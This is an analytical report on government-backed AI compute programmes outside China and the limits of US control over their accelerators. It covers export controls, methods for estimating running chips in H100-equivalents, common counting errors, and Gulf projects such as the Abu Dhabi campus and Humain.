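# Sovereign AI compute programmes outside China and the limits of US control over accelerators

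## What sovereign AI compute is, and what it means for the US to control a chip

Sovereign AI compute is AI computing capacity that a government places under national ownership, operation or law. Governments from France to the United Arab Emirates have paid for, hosted or sponsored such capacity, most of them since 2023. Nearly all of it runs on chips designed by American companies, and American companies operate or rent much of it. So a government can own AI chips on its own soil and still need US government approval for the next shipment, or an American company's cooperation to keep the ones it has running.

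Control over a chip comes in degrees. The US government may be able to block its sale, direct its use, observe what runs on it, or shut it down. "US reach" means any of these powers, whether US officials or American companies acting under US law use them.

### Accelerators, clusters and the people around them

An accelerator is a chip built for AI that performs thousands of calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a program largely step by step. Accelerators suit both training, which sets a model's internal numbers from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* sorts accelerators into three kinds: graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for video games and are the most widely used; chips that the buyer can reprogram after manufacture; and custom chips for a single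 purpose, such as Google's TPU. Up to 2025 the big technology companies mostly offered their custom chips only through their own cloud services, so a government that wanted to own accelerators generally bought GPUs.

A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a fast network. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training large models as tightly synchronised work across thousands of accelerators acting as one system. An AI data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling. Such sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and air alone cannot cool a rack of servers that uses more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts. A large training cluster is therefore hard to move once installed.

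Several organisations can be involved in one cluster, as an invented example shows. A mid-sized country allied with the United States has a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. The site owner is the national railway, which owns the land and the hall. The chip owner is a state investment fund. The operator is an American cloud company, which runs the servers, installs updates and decides who gets an account. A hospital group is a tenant, renting a fifth of the machines to run a model trained by a French company. The French company is the model developer and may not know who owns the site. An American AI company rents the other four-fifths to train its own models, so it is both a tenant and a model developer.

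Some real projects are simpler, and others are just as complicated. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts both kinds as sovereign. At Adastra2, a small French system with 112 AMD accelerators, one French public body owns the machine and another hosts and operates it. A government department owns the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud and the Emirati group G42 is responsible for its infrastructure, but the American company Oracle operates it, on more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs.

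### Where the chips come from, and how US law follows them

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips but owns no chip factories. The OECD cites 2025 estimates that put its share of the market for AI GPUs above 80 per cent; AMD, also American, is its nearest rival. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the chips, and its leadership said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix, which holds over half the market, and Samsung. Micron of the United States is the other main supplier. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that factories use to print their finest circuits.

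No country, including the United States, holds the whole chip supply chain, but American technology is used at nearly every stage. Dale (2025) points out in *Sovereign AI in 2025* that even ASML relies on core technologies and subsystems from the US.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. When a rule requires an export licence, the seller needs BIS's permission to send the item abroad, to resend it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new holder within a country. Whether a licence is required depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China, and a company headquartered in one of those countries can face stricter treatment even for a data centre somewhere else. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls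 to items that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment, so the controls can apply to a GPU that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in the Gulf without entering the US.

### What "sovereign" means

People disagree about how much independence "sovereign" implies. For Dale, full sovereignty would mean domestic control of everything from data and models to chips and the data centres that house them. Dale thinks China is arguably the only sovereign AI nation by that definition, but counts the US as sovereign "de facto" because it can pressure its foreign suppliers. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls this the "harder" notion and contrasts it with a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. The institute's researchers think the harder version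 is out of reach for most countries and warn that the softer one can create a false sense of security, since vendors keep their leverage.

Most recent writers use a definition close to the soft version. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) define sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI within a spectrum of interdependent arrangements. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) likewise describes a spectrum of strategies and rejects complete self-sufficiency.

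Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, go as far as writing the spectrum down as a formula. Their index is a weighted sum,

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where D, C, M and N stand for data, compute, models and norms, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The compute score is C = 1 − e^(−ax), with x for public spending and a for how productively the country spends it. More money buys more sovereignty, with diminishing returns. The trouble, for anyone interested in US control, is that C has no term for who can cut off the supply. Foreign dependence comes in separately, as a cost that a planner subtracts for being open to the world. Two countries with identical budgets and institutions would get the same compute score even if Washington could switch off one country's chips and not the other's.

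The *Sovereign AI Index* (CNAS, 2026) counts programmes that have material government support, an explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, and a substantial AI deployment. Infrastructure projects that disclose a budget must include at least $2 million in public money. The computing must be located in the country or, for shared programmes, in the region. A press release about a "strategic partnership" is not enough, but a cluster run by a foreign operator can qualify if a ministry, state fund or other public body is a party to the deal or funds it. These criteria are a reasonable way to find programmes, but they measure a government's commitment, and a project can meet all of them even if an American company runs it.

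Which countries count as having sovereign AI compute depends on the definition. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined nine large public cloud providers to determine how much AI compute each country hosts and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and chip vendors. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 33 countries hosted cloud sites with accelerators. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries had such sites under domestic ownership. Nvidia had supplied most of the chips. The study excluded state supercomputers and small local providers, so it probably understates how much domestically owned compute some countries have.

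### Why governments want it

CNAS groups the motives under security, economy, culture and autonomy. Different motives lead to different requirements. A defence ministry that wants to keep secret data from foreigners cares about where the cluster is and who runs it, while a government that hopes for jobs and start-ups may be content with any cluster that local firms can afford.

Concerns about language and culture lead governments to seek national models more than national hardware. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which is not the South Korean government's position, and that this answer spurred Korean efforts to build national models. One result of the government's programme is A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model from a consortium led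 by SK Telecom. SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to the CNAS index, so reliance on American chips did not prevent South Korea from pursuing its cultural aim.

A CNAS commentary (2026) attributed much of the appeal of sovereign AI to countries' concern that Washington may change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. A local data centre full of Nvidia GPUs gives them little protection against those risks.

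### Nvidia's part in spreading the term

Dale dates the rise of the phrase "sovereign AI" to European policy debates around 2020. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took it up in November 2023, on an earnings call and at a conference in Paris. Meinhardt and colleagues date its worldwide spread from February 2024, when Nvidia formally launched its sovereignty initiatives and Huang argued for sovereign AI at the World Government Summit in Dubai. By June 2026 they had found 25 countries in which Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its name for ready-made AI data centres, some of which can be running in 90 days. National telecoms companies are often partners. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

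Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in sovereign AI because its largest customers, the American cloud companies, are designing their own chips, and governments are new buyers with large budgets. In June 2025 Huang told an audience in London that Britain was the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure. Dale called the criticism "somewhat self-serving", since any such infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia chips. Yew and colleagues compare Nvidia to the oil company Esso, printing a map of Nvidia's sovereign AI work from a 2024 investor presentation beside a 1942 Esso map. They argue that a vendor who sells sovereignty also gets to define it, but acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect because oil companies extracted a resource, while Nvidia supplies one.

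Buyers still gain something from what Nvidia sells. When a domestic telecoms company runs the system, data stay in the country and no American cloud company controls access. Meinhardt and colleagues object that the buyer depends on American chipmakers instead, because software written for Nvidia's chips is costly to rewrite for a rival's, and the main rivals are American too.

### Five questions to ask of any cluster

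The country where a chip is located has the first claim over it, under what lawyers call the territorial principle. Its police can enter the building and its regulators can inspect it, powers that American officials don't have there.

The operator's nationality matters too, because states claim authority over their own companies abroad under the nationality principle. This gives Washington a legal claim over foreign data centres run by American companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned projects outside the US and found American operators at 18 per cent of them, or 48 per cent by investment value. These figures are rough, because the data end in 2024 and the review could identify no operator for about half the projects. The paper also cautions that the effect of a legal claim depends on enforcement, the company's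 cooperation and existing international agreements.

*Who uses it?* Remote access lets a customer use accelerators over a network without possessing them. If an American AI company rents an entire cluster, the host country's own researchers can't use it, whoever owns the chips. When the tenant is Chinese, policymakers in Washington worry that a company that could not buy the chips can use them anyway.

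One form of US control is the power to refuse the next delivery of chips. US controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. If a country already has a cluster, a refusal takes longer to have an effect. The machines keep running, but they fall behind as chip designers release a new generation every year or two.

Washington can still affect chips after delivery, most directly by ordering an American operator to close an account or shut down a service. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that European customers are exposed to such orders, and it is hard to see another reading. If there is no American operator, Washington has to work through the conditions of the original licence, or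 through software updates and repairs.

The invented cluster from earlier shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that after two years the government ends the American cloud company's contract, hands the servers to the national telecoms company, and gives the American tenant's share to universities.

| Question | Under the American operator | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | In the allied country | In the allied country |
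| Who operates it? | A US company | A domestic state company |
| Who uses it? | Mostly a US AI company | Domestic universities and hospitals |
| Can Washington refuse the next delivery? | Yes, by requiring a licence and denying it | Yes, in the same way |
| Can Washington affect the chips already there? | Yes, by an order to the operator | Only indirectly, through licence conditions, software or repairs |

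A tally of chips by country would show no change between the two columns, although the government has gained considerable day-to-day control. The handover would not help the government replace the chips, either. When the 10,000 GPUs wear out, the state fund will again seek to buy American-designed chips, and BIS will have the same power to block the sale.

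## Finding the programmes and counting the chips that are running

To judge how much AI computing a government has, an analyst needs a list of its projects, a count of the chips in each, and evidence that the chips are running. Announcements are usually good enough for the list, but they are much less useful for the chip count and for showing that the chips are running, because officials tend to announce money or megawatts, often years before anyone installs a server.

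The inventory can be a spreadsheet with one row per site. Each row needs the sponsor, the location, the chip model, the number of chips, the power supply, a date and source for every figure, and a status of announced, contracted or running. An announced project has only a public statement behind it, a contracted one has signed orders, and a running one has chips doing work, which are the only chips to count in the current stock.

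### The Sovereign AI Index

The Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS published in April 2026 and updated in August, is a good starting list. It listed 185 projects as of June 2026. Of these, 59 per cent (about 109) are infrastructure projects, 32 per cent build or adapt models, and 9 per cent assemble data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024.

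The money is far more concentrated than the projects. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

CNAS warns that these totals add together roadmaps, signals of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the source documents "do not consistently distinguish between these stages". A country with an ambitious plan can therefore rank above one with a finished supercomputer.

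Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The true share is probably higher, since some entries don't name a chip. For example, the entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish system with a $97 million budget, lists its accelerators as "not specified".

Missing information also makes it hard to tell whether projects are becoming more independent. Between the April release and the August update, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent. This may mean that more governments are managing their own projects, but it is poor evidence that they are relying less on American hardware, because a project can have no foreign partner and still run on foreign chips. For example, the only partners listed for SK Telecom's A.X K1 model are Korean, but it uses Nvidia GPUs.

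### Checking that the machines exist

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, checks large data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers look for the cooling units, backup generators and substations that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Permits for diesel generators often reveal how much power the owner expects to need.

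The cooling equipment gives a rough estimate of the power available to the computers. Epoch's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a site can remove, given the number and size of its fans. They think their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, but the method can produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A known chip count gives a better estimate, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes, but is harder to get.

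Satellite imagery works much better for giant campuses in the Gulf than for most sovereign clusters. Adastra2, the small French system, draws about 37 kilowatts inside an existing computing centre, so analysts can't find it by counting cooling fans in satellite images. For a machine like that, they have to rely on the technical description its owner publishes.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites in the database are American. A sovereign cluster's absence from it is weak evidence that the cluster does not exist.

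### Converting to H100-equivalents

Clusters contain different chips, so a comparison needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The calculation uses 8-bit arithmetic, the format of most frontier training runs. It leaves out "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the headline speed on Nvidia's data sheets but does not help with most work. The formula is:

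H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The A100 and H100 figures below, and all the prices, come from Epoch AI. The other speeds are Nvidia's specifications. The one for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is a preliminary figure from early 2026.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) | H100e per chip | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
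| A100 (2020) | 0.62 | 0.3 | $10,000–15,000 in 2022–23 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.98 | 1 | $22,000–30,000 in 2025 |
| B300, in eight-chip HGX servers | 4.5 | 2.3 | slightly below the GB300 |
| GB300, in 72-chip racks | 5.0 | 2.5 | $38,000–49,000 |
| Rubin, in 72-chip racks | 17.5 | 8.8 | no estimate |

If the only figure is a site's power, the analyst has to estimate the number of chips first:

number of chips = site power ÷ peak PUE ÷ IT power per chip

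Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its computing equipment ("IT power"). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. PUE may be higher in hot countries. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.8 for ordinary business facilities in hot climates.

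The IT power per chip is well above the chip's own rating, because processors, memory, fans and network switches also use electricity. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). A server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch's allowance of 14 per cent for equipment outside the servers brings this to 1.45 kilowatts. A 10-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.4 can therefore power about 4,900 H100s (10,000 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.45).

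Starting from money takes more assumptions. Epoch AI multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers negotiate. Together these come to about 1.71:

number of chips = hardware budget ÷ (chip price × 1.71)

A project's total budget also has to cover land, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI puts the full cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. At that ratio, a $1 billion data centre would have $684 million of hardware, enough for roughly 13,000 to 18,000 H100s at 2025 prices. As a check, $1 billion buys 26 megawatts of IT power, enough to run about 18,000 H100s, which is the top of that range.

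They agree because the imaginary budget pays only for a data centre. Real government budgets can cover other things too. The CNAS entry for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud gives a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B300 and GB300. Even at $49,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost less than $200 million, under 6 per cent of the budget. Most of the money must be for something else, and converting the whole budget into chips would overestimate their number by about a factor of ten.

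### A worked example: Humain's 27,000 GPUs

In October 2026 Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The first 14 megawatts would be HGX B300 systems with about 6,000 GPUs, and the other 70 megawatts would be Rubin systems with roughly 21,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026).

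The power per chip is:

- B300: 14,000 kW ÷ 6,000 = 2.3 kW
- Rubin: 70,000 kW ÷ 21,000 = 3.3 kW
- whole plan: 84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 = 3.1 kW

The last figure is an average of two quite different machines and describes neither. The computing performance also has to be worked out separately for each chip:

- B300: 6,000 × 4.5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 13,600 H100e
- Rubin: 21,000 × 17.5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 185,700 H100e
- whole plan: about 199,000 H100e

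That is about a seventh of the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre of 2026.

The estimate depends most on the chip model. If all 27,000 GPUs were B300s, the total would be 61,000 H100e, and if all were Rubins, it would be 239,000. Counting them as 27,000 H100s would give a total that is too low by a factor of seven. Estimates based on megawatts are no more reliable, because on Humain's figures a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e with H100s, 970 with B300s and 2,650 with Rubins.

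Whether the second phase happens matters almost as much, because the Rubin systems supply 93 per cent of the computing and were still subject to final agreements in October. Humain planned to start installing the B300s in the fourth quarter of 2026, but the Rubin systems have target dates between June and August 2027. So at the beginning of December 2026 the plan could have contributed at most 13,600 H100e to the running stock, and possibly nothing. American cloud companies are well ahead. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that four of them already had Rubin racks running in July 2026.

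The H100e calculation doesn't need power figures when the chip count is known, but they are a useful check on it. Japan's state-backed Noetra project plans 27,500 Rubin GPUs in 382 racks and 140 megawatts, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. That is 5.1 kilowatts per GPU, about 50% more than in Humain's plan for the same kind of rack. The most likely explanation is that Humain's 84 megawatts is IT power and Noetra's 140 megawatts is the power of the whole site. With a PUE of 1.4, Humain's 3.3 kilowatts per GPU becomes 4.7, within 10% of Noetra's figure. If Humain's Rubin systems did need 5.1 kilowatts per GPU out of the 70 megawatts, only about 13,750 GPUs would fit, and the whole plan would fall to 135,000 H100e.

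The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. This capacity is part of the Rubin phase, so the customer would get about 15,000 GPUs, or 133,000 H100e, which is two-thirds of the plan's computing power.

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure only peak arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model for users often waits for data from memory or from other chips. A ranking by H100e could therefore be misleading for a cluster that mostly serves users. Epoch AI published a separate index in November 2026 that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip links.

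### Common counting errors

The easiest mistake is to treat an announcement as a delivery. The warning signs are a round number, the words "up to", a deadline several years away, and no named site. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Later the same day, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 to both Humain and the Emirati company G42 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* explains that the revised plan included sites in the United States, so the 600,000 figure was not for Saudi Arabia alone.

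Academic papers can contain the same mistake. Syed and colleagues write in their introduction that Saudi Arabia "committed to" 18,000 Blackwell GPUs, and a few pages later that Humain "has procured" them, citing the same source both times. They also warn that spending data on sovereign AI are "often incomplete or promotional".

Those 18,000 chips are easy to count twice. Nvidia announced them in May 2025 as the first phase of Humain's programme. In November, Humain's press release *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* presented Elon Musk's company xAI as a partner in launching about 18,000 GB300s, "the first cluster announced earlier this year". Counting the Nvidia and xAI deals separately gives 36,000 chips. A sign of double counting is the same quantity of the same model announced with a different partner. Sometimes the overlap can't be settled. Humain's October 2026 announcement,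 for example, did not say whether its 84 megawatts counted towards earlier targets. It is safer to leave the 27,000 GPUs out of any total that already includes the 600,000.

Budgets have the same problem. The University of Cape Town's computing project has a grant of about $4.2 million within a wider partnership worth $78 million, and the CNAS entry includes a warning that the larger amount is not the project's budget.

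Mistaking site power for chip power also inflates the count. Dividing the earlier site's 10 megawatts by the H100's 700-watt rating gives 14,300 chips, nearly three times the correct figure. If a site's power divided by its claimed number of chips is close to the rating on the data sheet, the claim has left out the power used by the servers and cooling. The difference is large even for well-run sites. Epoch AI lists 99 data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and they need 20.4 gigawatts in total. Using actual electricity consumption instead of capacity makes the count too low, because average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

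Grid capacity can be an even less reliable guide to how many chips are running. In November 2026 Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one loan pays for roughly 25 megawatts of GPUs, while the other pays for grid equipment that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. Counting the full gigawatt as computing capacity would overstate the GPUs financed by a factor of about forty.

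The word "GPU" is ambiguous. Each Blackwell or Rubin chip contains two pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each piece as a GPU. Epoch AI found that the "6 million" Blackwell GPUs that Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 were 3 million whole chips. Dividing power by chips also suggests that Humain's 21,000 Rubin GPUs are whole chips. If they were half-chips, each whole chip would need 6.7 kilowatts, well above Noetra's 5.1. Noetra's own count is of whole chips, because its 382 racks hold 72 chips each, or 27,504 in total.

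Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years but does not subtract retired chips from its totals, so the totals never fall. Older chips add little computing power: 10,000 A100s from 2020 amount to about 3,150 H100e, or fewer than 400 Rubins. Counting them after they are retired can badly distort a country's chip count while barely changing its total computing power, unless the country has bought no chips since.

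### How many announced projects fail

There seems to be no published rate of delay or cancellation for sovereign AI projects, and the main datasets can't easily supply one. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only after construction has begun and only if its researchers see a significant chance of completion, so projects abandoned early never enter the database. The CNAS index includes early projects and marks each entry as operational or in development, but "in development" covers both projects that are on schedule and projects that have stalled.

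US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in January 2025. Syed and colleagues cite a forecast from the consultancy Gartner that power shortages will restrict 40 per cent of AI data centres by 2027. The forecast covers the whole industry, and a restricted data centre may still run at reduced capacity, so the 40 per cent figure can't be used as a cancellation rate.

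The gap between announced and running capacity is easier to see than the failure rate. Syed and colleagues count more than $200 billion of state-led commitments across the Global South between 2024 and 2026. At Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 5.3 gigawatts of IT power, a third of the total at the 99 data centres Epoch lists. But they also cite an International Energy Agency figure that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4 per cent of new data centre capacity. Some of the money may arrive later, and some was probably never meant for chips.

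Construction time explains much of the gap. Humain's first Nvidia shipment arrived in late 2025, according to Arabian Business, and the company hoped to have the chips running by the new year. Its larger sites are at a much earlier stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that building had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. A month later, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that the company was still seeking a contractor for another 100-megawatt site. These two projects don't belong in a count of running chips, though they aren't necessarily late.

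To measure the failure rate, an analyst would have to save a dated list of announcements and check every entry two or three years later, including those that nobody mentions any more. Until someone does that, applying a standard discount to announced capacity is guesswork. It is better to report the running chips as the present stock and show the contracted and announced ones separately, with their dates.

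## The Gulf programmes: state-backed owners, US chips and US tenants

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. In early December 2026, the first buildings of their largest project were not yet running. American companies expect to operate or rent many of the sites, and the US government decides who may receive the chips.

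### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, and the sovereign fund Mubadala backs it.

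Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, according to Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE*. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reported that G42 also pays for the buildings. OpenAI and other American companies will be the main users.

It is less clear who owns the land and the chips. An Emirati company is building on the site, so the landowner is probably G42 or an Emirati public body. The US government authorised G42 to buy GB300s in its own name, but since July 2026 OpenAI and Oracle have also been able to bring chips into the UAE without a licence. Ownership of the chips would matter if the partnership ended, because Oracle would have a claim to take home only those it owned.

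Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* (December 2026) reports that Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, has finished two buildings with 200 megawatts of computing capacity and is starting to commission them. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and equipment before customers move in, so the campus is not yet running. OpenAI had expected this first phase to go live in 2026 (*Introducing Stargate UAE*), so any delay is short. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was also about to hand over a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate.

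If a GB300 needs about 2.3 kilowatts, as Humain's B300s do, 200 megawatts can power about 87,000 chips, or about 62,000 if it also has to run the cooling. The finished buildings could therefore hold the equivalent of 157,000 to 220,000 H100s, roughly the same as Humain's entire October 2026 plan with Nvidia.

The other 4.8 gigawatts are still only planned, though Khazna is mobilising for the next phase. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in September 2026, in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, that the campus had apparently stopped using the name "Stargate" for its first phase. By then OpenAI had pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, although it said its work in the UAE was making good progress.

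### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 and has paid for most of its growth. In 2026 Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia B300 servers. One of the first customers was the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for regulatory inspections, fraud detection and business registration. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*, Humain said that customers were using more than 90 per cent of the cluster and that it planned to reach roughly 35 megawatts by mid-2027. That capacity would be enough for about 15,000 B300s, or 35,000 H100e, so Humain was probably running fewer in December 2026.

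Humain had hoped in August 2025 to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Both were still under construction in March 2026, when MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) gave their initial capacity as 100 megawatts each. A target of 35 megawatts for mid-2027 suggests that Humain will not fill either site with Nvidia chips soon, although it has also begun installing racks from Qualcomm, another American chip designer.

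American companies are mainly involved in the parts that Humain has yet to build. Under a framework agreement from November 2025, Humain and xAI would develop a data centre of more than 500 megawatts. The first cluster, the 18,000 GB300s mentioned earlier, would train xAI's Grok models, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. It would need about 58 megawatts including cooling, or roughly an eighth of the site's power. The rest of the site has no stated chip count.

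A second American partner, Amazon's cloud business AWS, would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to the Saudi Gazette. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) links the zone to a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia. Fattah and colleagues reported that in September 2026 Amazon gave a smaller figure of up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first AI Zone by 2028. That is enough power for about 22,000 B300s or 15,000 Rubins, at most about a seventh of the original number.

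Humain's plan to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips is larger still. If they were all GB300s, they would need about 1.4 gigawatts, three times the combined capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia in early 2026. Humain would need no export licence for the chips it installs in the United States, where American law would apply directly. For the chips it installs in Saudi Arabia, the only authorisation Washington has announced for Humain covers 35,000 chips, about 6 per cent of the 600,000.

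Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In May 2026, MEED Projects' *Humain* listed a 6-gigawatt campus in Riyadh at zero progress and valued it at $47.9 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a fully equipped campus of that size would cost $228 billion, so the listed value can't include the chips.

| Project | Owner | Operator | Main users | Status in December 2026 |
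|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, first 200 MW | G42 for the buildings; chips unclear | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and other US companies | Built, not yet running |
| Abu Dhabi, other 4.8 GW | G42 and partners | G42 with US companies | US cloud companies and approved providers | Planned |
| Humain's AI cloud | Humain | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies | Running, probably below 35 MW |
| Humain and xAI, 500 MW | Unclear | Unclear | xAI | Planned |
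| AWS zone in Riyadh | Unclear | AWS | AWS customers | Planned, up to 50 MW by 2028 |

The only project in the table that is running has a Saudi owner, a Saudi operator and Saudi customers. Most of the American operators and tenants that supporters of the Gulf deals often cite as a safeguard are not yet in place.

### The bargain with Washington

Washington's first demand concerned China. The UAE had long tried to keep close ties with both the US and China, which drew American scrutiny. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by DW, the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) describes the cut as part of what the UAE gave in return for Nvidia chips. Both accounts can be true if the 2025 deal confirmed a break the UAE had already made.

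In the May 2025 agreement, the two governments said they would reserve the campus's computing for American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". They also promised to tighten identity checks on customers, and the UAE agreed to prevent the diversion of chips. The published statement did not set a share of computing for Emirati users. An approved provider could be Emirati, so the wording allows a substantial local share.

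The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres, including those of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* reported that BIS described this as a commitment to "matching investments". BIS put no formula into its July 2026 rule, though the phrase suggests a dollar in the United States for every dollar in the Gulf.

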